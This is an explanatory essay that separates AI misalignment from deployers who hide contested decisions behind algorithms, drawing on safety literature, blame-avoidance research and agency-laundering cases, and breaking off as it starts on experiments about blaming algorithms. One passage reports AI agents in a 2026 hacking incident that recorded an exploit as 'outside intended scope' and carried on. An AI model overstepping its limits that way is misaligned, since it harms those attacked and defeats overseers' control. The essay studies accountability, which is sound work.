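# Telling AI misalignment apart from deployers who use AI to hide contested choices

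## Misalignment, obedience and the question of fault

When a government office or a company uses an AI system to make decisions that harm people, the system may have departed from its instructions, a failure that AI safety researchers call misalignment. Or it may have followed instructions that served an aim the people in charge did not want to defend in public. An investigator, judge, auditor or journalist who has to assign fault must work out which happened, and the two can look identical from the outside.

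Two invented towns, Northtown and Southtown, both pay housing support to people on low incomes. In both, the published rule ends the support once a household's income has exceeded a limit for three months in a row, and an AI system applies the rule. Northtown's officials enter the rule correctly, but the system misreads it and counts any three months of the year, consecutive or not. Four thousand households lose their rent money. Most of them live on seasonal work and exceed the limit in a few scattered months.

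Southtown's officials have promised savings they cannot find anywhere else. They instruct the system to count any three months of the year, tell the town council that new software is catching ineligible claims, and do not disclose the change. Four thousand households lose their rent money there too. When newspapers report the losses, both towns issue the same statement that the algorithm made an error.

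That statement is true in Northtown and false in Southtown. An auditor could study the households, the letters and the arithmetic of every cut and find no difference between the towns, because they differ in what the officials asked for.

### The terms

Misalignment means a system's departure from a stated target that someone fixed before the outcome was known. The target might be the intentions of the people who built the system or put it to work. The deployer is the person or body that puts a system to work on a task and sets its instructions, as the two towns did. The developer is the person or body that built or trained it. *Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) uses one word, "operator", for whoever creates, operates and controls a system, but notes that different entities could do each of these things. For example, a town may buy its software from a company, and the two may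 want different things from it.

Misuse is harm that a person with a harmful aim causes through a system that follows instructions, such as when a hacker gets a system to help attack a power grid. The system does not have to malfunction. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), writing about far larger disasters in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, observe that human misuse may begin with a system working exactly as intended.

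A contested goal is a deployer's aim that others with a legitimate interest would dispute if the deployer stated it openly. It need not be wicked. Reducing spending on benefits is ordinary politics, and Southtown's officials might have won the argument for it, but they preferred to avoid that argument.

Southtown does not fit well into AI developers' terms for risk. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's approach, sorts the risks of AI into four areas. In misuse, a user instructs the system to cause harm against the developer's intent. In misalignment, the system knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent. In mistakes, the system causes harm without knowing that its outputs will do so. Structural risks arise from interactions among many parties, where changing one person's behaviour would not have prevented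 the harm.

Suppose the company behind Southtown's software intends to let customers set any counting rule they like. Then neither the customer nor the system has acted against the developer's intent, so this is not misuse or misalignment. The system made no mistake, and the harm was not structural, because one official's change of mind would have prevented it. Shah and colleagues say their areas are not exhaustive, and they designed them to match safeguards to harms on the scale of humanity, so this is not a criticism of their scheme for that purpose. But an investigator who uses it to examine a benefits office will have no category for what happened in Southtown.

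Shah and colleagues would probably class the Northtown misreading as a mistake rather than misalignment, a term they reserve for harm that a system causes knowingly (in a very broad sense that includes learned biases). *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* uses the term more loosely. This guide for policymakers, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, counts a system as misaligned when its behaviour diverges from what its developers or users intended. It gives the mundane example of a chatbot that misses the context and advises someone to walk to a car wash. The looser usage suits an inquiry into fault better, because investigators have to establish whether the system did what its deployer wanted before they can ask why it did not.

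### Why the target has to come first

The definition requires a target fixed in advance because of an argument in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) against inferring misalignment from results. Nobody can observe an intention directly, and the word "intention" can refer to an explicit instruction, a broader goal, a consequence that someone expected, or an outcome that someone would have endorsed. After harm has occurred, a speaker can pick whichever of these the harm conflicts with, so almost any bad result can be called "unintended". If unintended results count as proof of misalignment, then misalignment can explain every failure and no evidence could count against it.

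In Southtown, this benefits the officials, who can say, perhaps sincerely, that they intended to save money and never intended anyone to be evicted. If that statement, made after the evictions, defines the software's target, then the software was misaligned, even though it carried out its instruction exactly.

A system can also be misaligned without doing harm, as Großmann points out, and an aligned system can do harm by accident or through effects outside the system. For example, if Northtown had had a year of steady work, with every household's income below the limit in all but one or two months, the misreading would have cost nobody any money, but the system would still have been reading the rule wrongly.

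Großmann compares the point to the law of negligence, which judges an act by what a person could know at the time. Suppose, he proposes, that an AI system in the year 2000 had invented the Transformer, the network design on which most current language models rest. Judged by the intentions and knowledge of the day, it would have done well. If Transformers contributed to some severe social harm decades later, a test based on consequences would reverse the verdict on the original system, although its conduct had not changed. Such a test also does not specify how long to wait before applying it.

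A 2026 incident gives an example of a firmer finding. AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks by taking their own actions, took part in a hacking attack involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The evaluation group METR investigated and called it a misalignment incident. Großmann relates that the agents' recorded reasoning contained signs that they had registered the attack as unintended and carried on. One wrote that the exploit was "outside intended scope", then that the task was impossible and its peers were doing the same. Because the limit existed before the attack and the record shows an agent crossing it, an investigator could reach the finding of misalignment without knowing how much damage followed.

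A target fixed in advance may still be vague, and Großmann himself holds that human intentions can be ambiguous even at the moment of deployment. Northtown had a precise rule. If its officials had typed only "reduce overpayments", both ways of counting might have satisfied the instruction, and the finding would be about the officials, who had not given the system a target clear enough to depart from.

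Outcomes are still useful evidence. If the published rule should have ended support for about three hundred households and the system ended it for four thousand, that is an excellent reason to open an inquiry. But the number of cuts is informative only when compared with the rule. On its own, it proves nothing about the software or the officials. A critic who concludes from four thousand cuts that Northtown must have wanted them is reasoning backwards from harm, as is a spokesman who concludes that the machine went wrong.

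### A narrower and a wider meaning

Fixing the target in advance doesn't settle whose target it should be. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence that more than a hundred experts helped to prepare, defines misalignment as an AI's tendency to use its abilities against human intentions, values or norms. Depending on the context, these may be those of developers, users, specific communities or society as a whole. So the definition covers two rather different complaints, that an AI acted against its developers' intentions and that it acted against the values of users or the wider public.

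In the narrower sense, a system is misaligned when it departs from what some named party intended. Bengio and colleagues themselves use the word this way when they explain how misalignment arises. In one of their examples, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Everyone can agree that this was a failure without discussing whether collecting coins is good for society.

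The narrower meaning also appears in commercial practice. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guidance page for people who build on its models, describes monitoring that checks whether an agent is properly interpreting the user's instructions when it does something consequential, such as transferring sensitive data. A warning means that someone should review the agent's actions, but OpenAI cautions that it does not establish that the agent acted against instructions. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, released in September 2026 with six reports of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour, uses a looser boundary. Such behaviour need not contradict anyone's instructions, so a reader still has to ask what the model was supposed to be aligned with.

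In the wider sense, a system is misaligned when it conflicts with society's interests, whatever its deployer wanted. Korinek and Balwit call alignment with the deployer's goals direct alignment and alignment with society's interests social alignment, and they give an example of each failing. Ted builds a tool to screen job applicants and leaves race out of the training data to avoid racial bias. The tool still infers race from names, addresses and schools and makes biased decisions, which is a failure of direct alignment. Mark builds a recommendation system to maximise the time people spend on a social network, learns that it is sharply increasing political polarisation, and changes nothing. His system achieves the goal he gave it but harms society, which is a failure of social alignment.

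Southtown's software is in the same position as Mark's. It is aligned in the narrower sense, because it did what its deployer wanted, but misaligned in the wider sense, at least for anyone who thinks society has an interest in a town following its own published rules. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue that a hypothetical AI more capable than people at nearly everything would pursue bad outcomes if it fully served humans with thoughtless or malicious goals. They add that people can carry out a harmful plan through a system only if it is aligned enough for them to control it. The same is true in a benefits office. Southtown's officials could not have relied on the software for their savings if it had followed counting rules erratically, so proof that it worked well strengthens the case against the deployer.

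The wider meaning has some merit. An engineer who called Southtown's software aligned would be correct, but the households could reasonably ask what use the word was. However, society's interests are a poor standard for measuring alignment. Korinek and Balwit accept that ideal social alignment is unattainable in practice and settle for a partial ranking of outcomes. Großmann argues that human values conflict between groups, change over time, and may change because of the AI systems themselves.

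The wider meaning creates a worse problem for an inquiry into fault, because it uses one word for both a machine that disobeyed and a machine that obeyed a bad order. A Southtown official who announces that "the system was misaligned" would be telling the truth in the wider sense, but most listeners would assume the narrower one and blame the software. An investigator has to say which meaning a finding uses. The narrower one is better because it separates the system's conduct from the choice of goal.

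A finding of misalignment is also incomplete unless it identifies who the system is misaligned with. If the developer's contract had forbidden customers to end benefits without a human check, Southtown's software would have been aligned with the town but misaligned with the company that built it.

### Four kinds of case

An investigator can consider separately whether the system did what the deployer asked and whether the deployer could have defended the goal openly. The answers combine into four kinds of case, which variations on the two towns can illustrate.

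| | Deployer could defend the goal openly | Deployer could not defend it openly |
|---|---|---|
| **System did what the deployer asked** | *Open policy.* A council votes in public to count any three months; the quarrel is with the vote. | *Hidden goal.* Southtown: the software carried out a change that officials concealed. |
| **System did not do what the deployer asked** | *Plain misalignment.* Northtown: the software misread a published rule. | *Hidden goal with a malfunction.* Southtown's software also cuts off pensioners whom the officials meant to spare. |

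The question about the goal is whether the deployer could have stated it, with reasons, to the people it affects and to those whose job is to question it. The answer does not depend on whether the investigator approves of the goal. A council that argues for a harsh rule in open session and wins has a contested goal but has hidden nothing. A deployer can also keep its method secret without hiding its goal. A tax office, for example, may have good reason to conceal what triggers an audit while saying openly that it is looking for evasion. If the deployer could not have openly stated its goal and reasons, and the machine appears to have made the choice, the deployer may be engaged in agency laundering, which means using a process or machine to obscure one's own responsibility.

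Korinek and Balwit distinguish three points at which a goal can go wrong: the people in charge may fail to work out what they want, they may convey it badly, or the system may translate it badly into action. Northtown's failure came at the third point. If its officials had typed "three months" and forgotten "in a row", the households would have noticed no difference, but the error would have been the town's own. The system would have followed the typed words but not the rule the officials meant to apply, so whoever makes a finding has to state which of these they judged the system against.

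Misalignment alone does not clear the deployer either. Northtown may have skipped testing, or left the first hundred letters of complaint unopened. Großmann, who doubts that alignment can cure AI's harms, insists that delegating actions to AI should not erase human or institutional responsibility, and that those who deploy AI agents should remain identifiable and accountable. The remedies also differ. Repairing the software would restore the rent money in Northtown, but Southtown's software has no fault to repair, and a new system with the same instruction would make the same cuts.

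Cases that combine a hidden goal with a malfunction are probably the easiest to misjudge. The fault that cut off the pensioners is real, engineers can demonstrate it, and the town can sincerely apologise for it. An investigator who stops there will explain why the pensioners were cut off but miss what happened to the four thousand households.

An inquiry can guard against this in four steps. It first finds out what the deployer asked for, because without a record of the request it cannot test whether the system did as asked. It then carries out that test, establishes who knew of the harm and could have stopped it, and finally divides the fault among those who contributed. These may include a developer that could have built the system to refuse.

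## How delegating a decision can hide who made it

Southtown's officials could have changed the counting rule without software, by sending their clerks a memo, and the clerks would have cut off the same four thousand households. But the memo would have had somebody's name on it, and a clerk who disliked it could have shown it to a reporter. With the software, the officials could make the change and appear only to have bought a better tool.

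Political scientists call this blame avoidance, meaning anything officials or organisations do to prevent or deflect blame, before or after a harm. Much of their research concerns pensions, committees and central banks, but the same ways of avoiding blame apply to algorithms with little change.

### Why officials give up credit to escape blame

Voters generally react more strongly to a loss than to a gain of the same size. In 1986 the political scientist R. Kent Weaver argued that politicians therefore care more about escaping blame than about winning credit. *Anticipatory and reactive forms of blame avoidance* (Hinterleitner and Sager, 2016) quotes his explanation that politicians who fail to avoid blame "are likely to find themselves unemployed" and can then pursue no other goal. In Southtown, the savings might please each taxpayer slightly, but a household that loses its rent money will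 remember it at the next election.

Weaver (1988), in *Automatic Government*, examined why American politicians adopted indexation, the automatic adjustment of a payment or a tax threshold for inflation. By 1988 programmes with indexing provisions made up more than a third of the federal budget, even though indexation seems to run against politicians' interests. Without it, they could vote for a rise in Social Security pensions in an election year and take the credit. Weaver studied the debates over six policies (Social Security, food stamps, congressional pay, dairy price supports, the minimum wage and income tax brackets) and concluded that politicians had often given up the credit because they worried more about being blamed for unpopular decisions. Congressional pay is the easiest of the six to understand, since a member whose salary rises by formula never has to vote for the rise.

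Indexation, which needs only simple arithmetic, is an early case of automating a decision to escape blame. The same approach can also make cuts. If Southtown had fixed its income limit in cash and left it there while wages rose, some households would have lost support every year without anyone voting to remove them. One large difference from AI is that an indexing formula is in the statute, where anyone can read it. Indexation therefore hides only the moment of decision, whereas Southtown's software also hid the rule.

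Legislators can also hand the unpleasant part of a decision to another body. Fiorina (1982), in *Legislative Choice of Regulatory Forms*, asked why the US Congress so often sets up a regulatory agency instead of writing a law for the courts to enforce. One possible answer in the literature is that legislators want to avoid the political and other burdens of regulating directly. If they order an agency to clean up an industry, they can take credit for the order and then join the complaints when the agency closes a factory. A council could do the same with an algorithm by voting for "payment accuracy", leaving a software team to define an inaccurate payment, and then protesting on behalf of the households that lose money.

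Fiorina listed other possible answers, including a sincere belief that agencies do the job better, ideologies that favour delegation, and uncertainty about how regulation will turn out. Most of the answers are compatible with one another, and Fiorina drew no firm conclusion about which matters most. An investigator has reason for similar caution, because officials who hand a decision to an algorithm may also have several motives at once.

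### Three strategies and when officials use them

In a 2011 book that Hinterleitner and Sager draw on, the political scientist Christopher Hood sorted methods of blame avoidance into three strategies. In one, the presentational strategy, officials try to shape what the public thinks of a bad event by excusing, justifying or reframing it. An official who says "the algorithm made an error" is using this strategy.

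In an agency strategy, officials shift responsibility to others by delegating a decision, spreading it among many people or postponing it. Hinterleitner and Sager give the example of officials who frequently rely on expert commissions to back up their decisions to grant early parole to potentially dangerous criminals. A parole board can use a computer-generated risk score in the same way.

A policy strategy means choosing rules and routines that leave as little as possible for anyone to be blamed for. Indexation is one example. Another is a system that automatically ends a household's support when the household crosses a threshold, so that no official decides its case. Southtown's purchase served all three strategies because it gave the officials an automatic routine, a supplier to blame and a ready-made excuse.

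Hinterleitner and Sager separate anticipatory blame avoidance, which comes before a harm is publicly known, from reactive blame avoidance, which comes after. Beforehand, officials try to keep a risky matter off the political agenda and prepare their position in case it gets there. Afterwards, they try to avoid consequences for themselves. Agency and policy strategies mostly have to be in place early, because officials can seldom arrange them quickly and a hasty delegation isn't credible. Once they are being blamed, officials rely on presentation, and may also launch an inquiry, propose a symbolic reform or demote a subordinate.

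With an algorithm, officials might do the anticipatory work by dividing a decision among a vendor, a data team and a benefits office, and by leaving the important setting out of the council's papers. They might do the reactive work by suspending the software and commissioning an audit of its code. In Southtown, such an audit would help the officials, because the auditors would spend months looking for a fault in software that had none.

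Public blame requires a perceived loss and somebody who seems responsible for it. Using an algorithm makes it harder to see who is responsible, especially when so many parties shaped the system that an outsider can't tell who chose what. It does little to hide the loss from a household that can't pay its rent.

Anticipatory blame avoidance has a drawback, because an official who has hidden a decision cannot take credit if it turns out well. Hinterleitner and Sager therefore expect more of it in fields where blame is likely, and cutting benefits is surely one of those. It is hard to observe, because there is no scandal when it works very well, so investigators mostly see cases where it partly failed. Officials can also use a complicated structure to avoid blame when somebody else built it for good reasons. The most useful research strategy that Hinterleitner and Sager mention, at least for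 a single case, is to trace an arrangement back to the decisions that created it.

### Delegation and the slack it leaves

Economists and political scientists describe delegation as a relation between a principal, who hands over a task, and an agent, who carries it out. In this sense, an agent can be any delegate, including a person or an AI. The principal cannot watch everything, and the agent may know more about the task or want something different. The agent's resulting freedom to act against the principal's wishes is called agency slack. Principals try to reduce it by choosing agents carefully, instructing them precisely, checking their work and dismissing bad ones.

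Misalignment is a form of agency slack. Northtown's officials were the principal, their software was the agent, and its misreading of the rule was a departure they had neither wanted nor noticed. This can happen even if software has no wishes of its own, as long as it has room to do something other than what the principal asked.

Before a harm occurs, a principal usually wants its agent to have as little slack as possible. Afterwards the incentive reverses, because the more freedom the agent seems to have had, the less the principal seems to have done. A deployer who arranges a result and then blames the machine is claiming that the machine had slack when it did not. Southtown's officials, for example, knew how the software would count because they had given it the method.

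A principal may be able to get the result it wants without ordering it, by picking an agent whose answer is predictable. Suppose Southtown had tested three products on last year's claims and bought the one that removed the most households. The officials could truthfully say that they had never told the software to cut anybody off, even though they had known roughly what it would do and had bought it for that reason.

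### Which delegates draw blame away

Some forms of delegation deflect blame better than others. *Blame shifting and blame obfuscation* (Heinkelmann-Wild, Zangl and colleagues, 2023) notes that scholars had mostly assumed that delegation deflects blame without measuring the effect, and tests it on two disputed European Union policies. The paper calls a delegate independent if governments do not control it, as with a central bank, and external if governments enlisted it but did not create it, as with a private company or a foreign state.

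They expected independence to shift blame, because critics cannot plausibly blame a government for a decision that somebody else was entitled to make. They expected an external delegate to make blame less common overall, because journalists and opposition parties pay less attention to private firms and foreign governments than to their own government, and those outside bodies usually have to disclose less.

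To find out, they searched seven quality newspapers, two each from Germany, France and Austria plus the *Guardian*, and coded 424 statements that held a named actor responsible for one of the policies. One policy was the rescue of indebted countries in the euro area. In 2010 member states relied mainly on rescue funds they controlled, and in the following year 62 per cent of 112 statements blamed the governments. From July 2012 the independent European Central Bank took on much of the task. The number of statements in the year after that, 89, was not significantly lower. However, the share blaming the governments fell to 34 per cent, and the share blaming the bank rose from 8 to 43 per cent.

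The other policy was control of the Mediterranean border. When governments moved from relying on Frontex, the EU's own border agency, to supporting the Libyan coast guard, the number of statements in a year fell from 164 to 59. The governments' share of the blame fell from 38 to 31 per cent, which was not a statistically significant change. They were blamed less because there was less blame overall. Newspapers still reported the suffering of migrants, but increasingly as something happening in Libya.

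Both crises were also easing over time, which could by itself reduce blame. Heinkelmann-Wild and colleagues reply that this should have affected the two policies in the same way, and it did not. Their reply is partly convincing, but it assumes that the two crises eased to a similar degree. The newspapers also came from countries that the policies hit less hard than they hit Greece or Italy. The study is reasonable evidence that how a decision is delegated matters, but two policies can't show how much it would matter in a town's benefits office.

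Applied to algorithms, the findings suggest that a system from a private vendor would attract less blame overall than one written by a town's own staff. Officials could shift blame onto the system only if people believed that it decides for itself. Southtown's officials chose their software's settings, so it was entirely dependent on them, but their statement presented it as independent. Heinkelmann-Wild and colleagues argue that such misrepresentation is risky for politicians because a public dispute spreads information about who controls whom. Proprietary software probably weakens that safeguard, because outsiders may never see the settings. A central bank also has a president whom critics can name, and it would take experiments to learn whether people will blame a machine in the same way.

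The study also implies that delegation can deflect blame whether or not anyone delegated for that purpose, so investigators can't treat officials' escape from criticism as evidence that they planned it. Heinkelmann-Wild and colleagues conclude that governments should delegate to independent or external bodies only if they add another way to hold themselves to account.

### The five conditions of agency laundering

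A theory of blame avoidance explains why officials delegate, but not when they do wrong by it. Rubel, Castro and Pham (2019), in *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*, offer a definition of the wrong. They compare it to money laundering, in which a criminal mixes illicit cash with honest takings so that nobody asks where it came from. A person launders agency when all five of these conditions hold:

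1. The person is morally responsible for some domain.
2. The person ensures that something else, which may be a process, another person or an organisation, has some causal responsibility in that domain.
3. The person attributes morally relevant qualities to what this delegate does, such as neutrality, relevance or reliability, either openly or by implication.
4. By bringing in the delegate and vouching for it in this way, the person obscures the extent of their own causal responsibility.
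5. As a result, the person fails to account adequately for events in the domain for which they are morally responsible.

Rubel and colleagues develop their meaning of "morally responsible" from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's story of a ship's captain who gets drunk and wrecks the ship. The captain's role included keeping the ship safe, and his drinking is a key part of any explanation of the wreck. He must also have had the capacity to be responsible, which someone might lack because they were ill or had no access to the relevant facts. Ignorance excuses only people who could not reasonably have found out. A person who meets all these conditions owes others an account of their reasons and intentions that those others can understand.

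Their main example is a department chair at an invented university who controls the curriculum and wants to abolish phlogiston studies. (Chemists once believed that burning released a substance called phlogiston.) She could do it alone, but the department's phlogiston scholars would be furious. So she gives the decision to a committee of people she knows want to abolish the subject. When the scholars complain, she replies that the committee made the decision.

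All five conditions hold. The curriculum is her responsibility. The committee becomes part of the cause, and by appointing it she implies that it will weigh the evidence fairly. The committee also hides the fact that she arranged the result, so she never explains why she wanted the subject gone. Rubel and colleagues allow that abolishing phlogiston studies may have been the right decision. They object that her colleagues no longer know what to ask her. Her colleagues will ask why she set up a committee, when she needs to explain why she wanted this outcome.

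In a variation called "Democratic Chair", the chair again wants to abolish the subject and again knows how the vote will go, because the subject has so few supporters that any full committee would have a majority against it. But she delegates because she believes the department should be governed democratically. The first three conditions still hold, and plausibly the fourth does too. The fifth does not, because she really does have to account only for setting up the committee.

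Both chairs could predict the answer, so predictability alone does not prove laundering. It shows that the delegate had no slack in practice, and an investigator must then ask whether the delegator chose the arrangement to get that answer. One test is to imagine that the committee had been likely to save phlogiston studies. The democratic chair would still have appointed it, but the other would have found different members. Real chairs can have mixed motives, and the definition does not clearly settle the case of one who believes in committees and is also relieved to avoid a quarrel.

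Uber provides a similar pair of examples from business. Its app used to remind drivers when they were close to an earnings goal, to keep them working. Rubel and colleagues do not count this as laundering, because Uber openly described it as an incentive. The app also told drivers when it expected "surge" prices, the higher fares that apply when passengers outnumber cars. Drivers who responded helped supply meet demand, but sometimes arrived to find that the surge had ended. Travis Kalanick, then Uber's chief executive, said of these fares that "the market is setting the price." But Uber had designed the payment system and sent the prompts, so the market did not have the independence that Kalanick attributed to it.

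### Two public cases: Houston and Loomis

In 2012 the Houston Independent School District set out to improve its teaching by dismissing its least effective teachers. It scored teachers with EVAAS, a proprietary system from the company SAS that estimates a teacher's contribution to students' progress from annual test results. In the first three years the district removed between 20 and 25 per cent of the teachers rated ineffective. The teachers sued, and Rubel and colleagues report that in 2017 a federal court sided with them on the claim that the district had denied them due process.

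Teachers could not check their scores because the method was secret, and the district had no procedure for finding clerical or coding errors. The district would not have corrected such errors even if it had found them. It told teachers that changing one person's score would mean paying to rerun the analysis for the whole district and might change everyone else's score.

Rubel and colleagues find all five conditions in Houston. The district was responsible for hiring and firing, and it used the scores in those decisions. It vouched for EVAAS as a reliable measure of student progress, but students' progress is different from how much a particular teacher contributed to it. The American Statistical Association warned in 2014 that most studies find teachers have only a small effect on test scores, and that the errors in such measures are large enough to make rankings unstable. By repeating that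 EVAAS measured progress reliably, the district obscured its own choice to dismiss people for results they may not have caused, and it then told them they were ineffective without having shown it.

The fourth condition is the weakest part of this argument. Nobody doubted that the district was dismissing the teachers, and it was open about its goal. Nothing in the account suggests that the district could predict which teachers would score badly, or that it chose EVAAS to get rid of particular people, as the chair chose her committee. If the district laundered anything, it was the choice of standard. Calling the Houston case "laundering" without this explanation would lead many readers to imagine a plot.

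In the other case, Rubel and colleagues find no laundering. Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to crimes related to a drive-by shooting. COMPAS, a proprietary tool that estimates the risk of reoffending, rated him a high risk, and the judge mentioned the rating when imposing a sentence in the maximum range. The tool's developer, Northpointe, had stated clearly that COMPAS was not designed for sentencing. But the judge also gave other reasons, including Loomis's admitted conduct and his behaviour under earlier supervision.

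The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence because those independent reasons supported it. The court also barred trial judges from using the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and it required reports containing a score to include warnings about the tool's limits. Rubel and colleagues argue that this leaves responsibility with the judge, who must still account for the sentence. If the judge had merely written that the court agreed with COMPAS, they would call that laundering, even if the judge had privately thought the case through.

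However, the judge may have reached the decision because of the score and found the other reasons afterwards. The judge's reasons would then hide the machine's influence, which is the reverse of what happened in Southtown. Requiring judges to write down independent reasons makes laundering harder, but it cannot guarantee that those reasons decided the case. Officials who approve a machine's output without really deciding anything present a similar problem.

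### When nobody seems to be responsible

In some cases the deployer did not foresee the result. In 2017 the news organisation ProPublica found that Facebook's automated system would sell advertisements aimed at users in an openly anti-Semitic category, and that it suggested further categories to enlarge the audience. Facebook's chief operating officer, Sheryl Sandberg, said the company had never intended or anticipated this use. Rubel and colleagues accept that this was no doubt true, but they still call the case laundering, because Facebook had chosen to build a system that sold advertisements with as little human supervision as possible, and its response drew attention to the algorithm and away from that choice.

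Investigators will find it harder to answer the claim that nobody could have foreseen or controlled what the system did. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines can create a "responsibility gap". Because such a machine can change its own rules during use, he reasoned, nobody has enough control over its actions to take responsibility for them. One of his examples is an AI toy that injures a child while the toy is learning to move around a new home.

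In a responsibility gap, if such gaps exist, nobody can be held responsible, whereas in agency laundering somebody is responsible and obscures it. Rubel and colleagues separate the two by looking beyond the moment of injury. Suppose the manufacturer sold the toy without fully testing whether it could knock over a toddler. Nobody may have controlled the toy's last movement, but the manufacturer decided whether to test it, how heavy to make it and whether to sell it for use around small children. If the manufacturer answered complaints by saying that machine learning is opaque and nobody could have anticipated the injury, it would be using the theory of the responsibility gap to launder its agency.

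Rubel and colleagues leave open whether genuine gaps exist. They probably do not need to settle the question, and neither does an investigator in most cases. A manufacturer could honestly say that the injury was unforeseeable if it had tested the toy thoroughly, published the results and warned parents of the remaining risk, but not if it had skipped the tests.

### Good reasons for delegating

But people also often delegate for good reasons. Patients leave the choice of drug to doctors, who know more about it. Consistency is another good reason, and it applies even to Weaver's leading example. *The More It Changes, the More It Stays the Same*, a chapter on automatic indexing in taxes and pensions, points out that indexing may keep a policy the same, by some measure, while circumstances change. A pension that rises with prices buys as much next year as it does now. Legislators who want that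 result have a good reason to stop voting on pension increases every year, whether or not they also want to avoid blame.

The reply is a good objection to treating delegation as suspicious in itself, but the five conditions do not do that, as the democratic chair shows. Expertise justifies delegating only the questions the delegate is expert in. SAS may have known better than anyone in Houston how to estimate progress from test scores, but deciding whether to dismiss people based on the estimate was the district's job. Consistency is a reason to automate the application of a rule, but not to conceal the rule. Southtown's software used the same undisclosed method to count every household's months.

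Good reasons are also easy to state in public, so an investigator can look for statements of them. Officials who bought a system for its accuracy probably said so at the time and have some evidence of it. Such statements are only a clue, since Southtown's officials also announced their purchase and praised the software in public, but didn't mention the setting.

The philosopher John Danaher makes a bolder defence in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022), arguing that responsibility gaps are sometimes welcome. Some choices are tragic, meaning that no option satisfies all the competing moral claims, as when a doctor has one ventilator and two patients who need it. Danaher says people cope by persuading themselves that the choice was not tragic, passing it to somebody else, or making it themselves and living with the psychological burden. Each response has drawbacks,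 and passing the choice to another person only moves the burden. A machine doesn't bear that burden, so delegating to it could be easier on people, provided that they accept the resulting gap in responsibility.

This is a serious argument for some uses of machines, and it doesn't require deception. A hospital could announce before an epidemic that a system would allocate its ventilators, publish the criteria and spare its doctors from choosing between two patients at the bedside. But the gap covers at most the decision about each patient. The hospital would still have to answer for the criteria, because somebody has to decide whether the system favours the youngest patient, the sickest or the first to arrive.

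The defence is also open to abuse, since almost any painful cut can be described as tragic. Southtown's officials made their decision when they changed the counting rule, and using the software only spared them from having to explain it. They might still say that they had to choose between tenants and taxpayers, and that no human being should have to bear such a decision.

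## Whether delegating to a machine shifts blame: the experiments

Southtown's officials blamed the algorithm because they expected people to accept the excuse. Experiments can test whether people do, by asking observers to judge or punish somebody who delegated a decision. Experiments can also test whether people behave worse when they have a delegate to blame. The two results may differ, because officials choose how to act before they learn whether anyone will believe them.

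### Delegating to a person, a die or a messenger

The clearest evidence that delegation shifts blame comes from a game that did not involve AI. In *Shifting the Blame*, Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) put students in Zurich into groups of four to divide 20 points, each worth three Swiss francs. The first player could choose a fair division, which gave everyone five points, or an unfair one, which gave the first two players nine points each and the other two, the receivers, one point each. The first player could also hand the choice to the second, who gained just as much from the unfair division and could not refuse the task. Afterwards, one of the receivers could pay a point to take up to seven points away from the others.

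In the main version, with 144 participants, receivers took an average of 4.27 points from a first player who chose the unfair division directly. When the first player delegated and the second player chose the unfair division, receivers took 1.31 points from the first player, about 70 per cent less, and 3.96 from the second.

The players seem to have expected this. The share of first players who delegated was 17 per cent when receivers could not punish and 56 per cent when they could. Delegating was also the most profitable choice, earning an expected 5.93 points after punishment, compared with 4.80 for choosing the fair division and 4.73 for choosing the unfair one. Another 96 students played the game ten times. The receivers among them never learned to punish delegators more, and the share of first players who delegated rose from 53 per cent in the first five rounds to 66 per cent in the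 last five.

Bartling and Fischbacher propose a measure of responsibility that predicted punishment better than measures based on inequality or unkind intentions. It divides responsibility according to how much each player's move raised the chance of the unfair division. In the main version, about 39 per cent of groups ended with that division, so 39 per cent can serve as the starting chance. Delegating raised the chance to 40 per cent, the share of delegates who chose unfairly, and a delegate's unfair choice raised it to 100. The first player therefore caused about one percentage point of the 61-point rise, and the delegate caused the rest. This calculation is only a rough guide to actual punishment, because receivers gave the first player a quarter of the punishment that the two players shared. The measure depends on what receivers expected, which may have differed from these frequencies.

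On this measure, if a delegate is certain to choose the unfair division, delegating alone raises the chance of that division to 100 per cent, and the delegator bears all the responsibility. Southtown's software was certain to count scattered months because the officials had told it to. Observers who knew about that setting would therefore have no reason to spare the officials blame, but observers who thought the software had worked out its own method might blame the software.

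People do not always reason so carefully about who had a choice. Oexl and Grossman (2013) studied players who acted selfishly through an intermediary with no power to make the outcome fair. Receivers punished these players less than players who acted selfishly in person. When the intermediary could only pick between two unfair outcomes, receivers also punished the intermediary more than when the first player picked one directly. They did not add this punishment when the intermediary could only start a random draw. A delegate seems to attract extra blame only if it appears to be choosing, even if the choice makes no difference to how anyone is treated.

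A machine may look less like a chooser than a person does. In another version of the Zurich game, with 132 participants, first players could delegate to a computerised die that had a 40 per cent chance of picking the unfair division. When it did, receivers took 2.98 points from the first player, compared with 4.64 when the first player made the unfair choice directly. Delegating to the die reduced the punishment by about a third, roughly half the reduction from delegating to a person. Only 39 per cent of first players used the die, compared with 56 per cent who delegated to a person, but with so few groups that difference could be due to chance.

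Involving someone else can even increase punishment. In *Shifting blame?*, Garofalo and Rott had a spokesperson announce another player's decision. When blame could be shifted, receivers punished both the decision maker and the spokesperson more often and more heavily for an unfair division than when the decision maker announced it. Garofalo and Rott attribute the increase to the spokesperson's style of delivery. Delegating the announcement therefore has a different effect from delegating the decision.

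### When the delegate is an algorithm

Scholars of law and ethics have worried that a judge who follows an algorithm will escape blame for a mistake, while a judge who overrules it will face more. *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers* (Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy, 2024) reports two preregistered experiments that tested this. Respondents read about a judge who gave probation to a repeat drunk driver. The driver then caused another drunken accident and killed a pedestrian. The judge decided alone in some versions, and in others followed or rejected advice from an algorithm, a probation officer or both.

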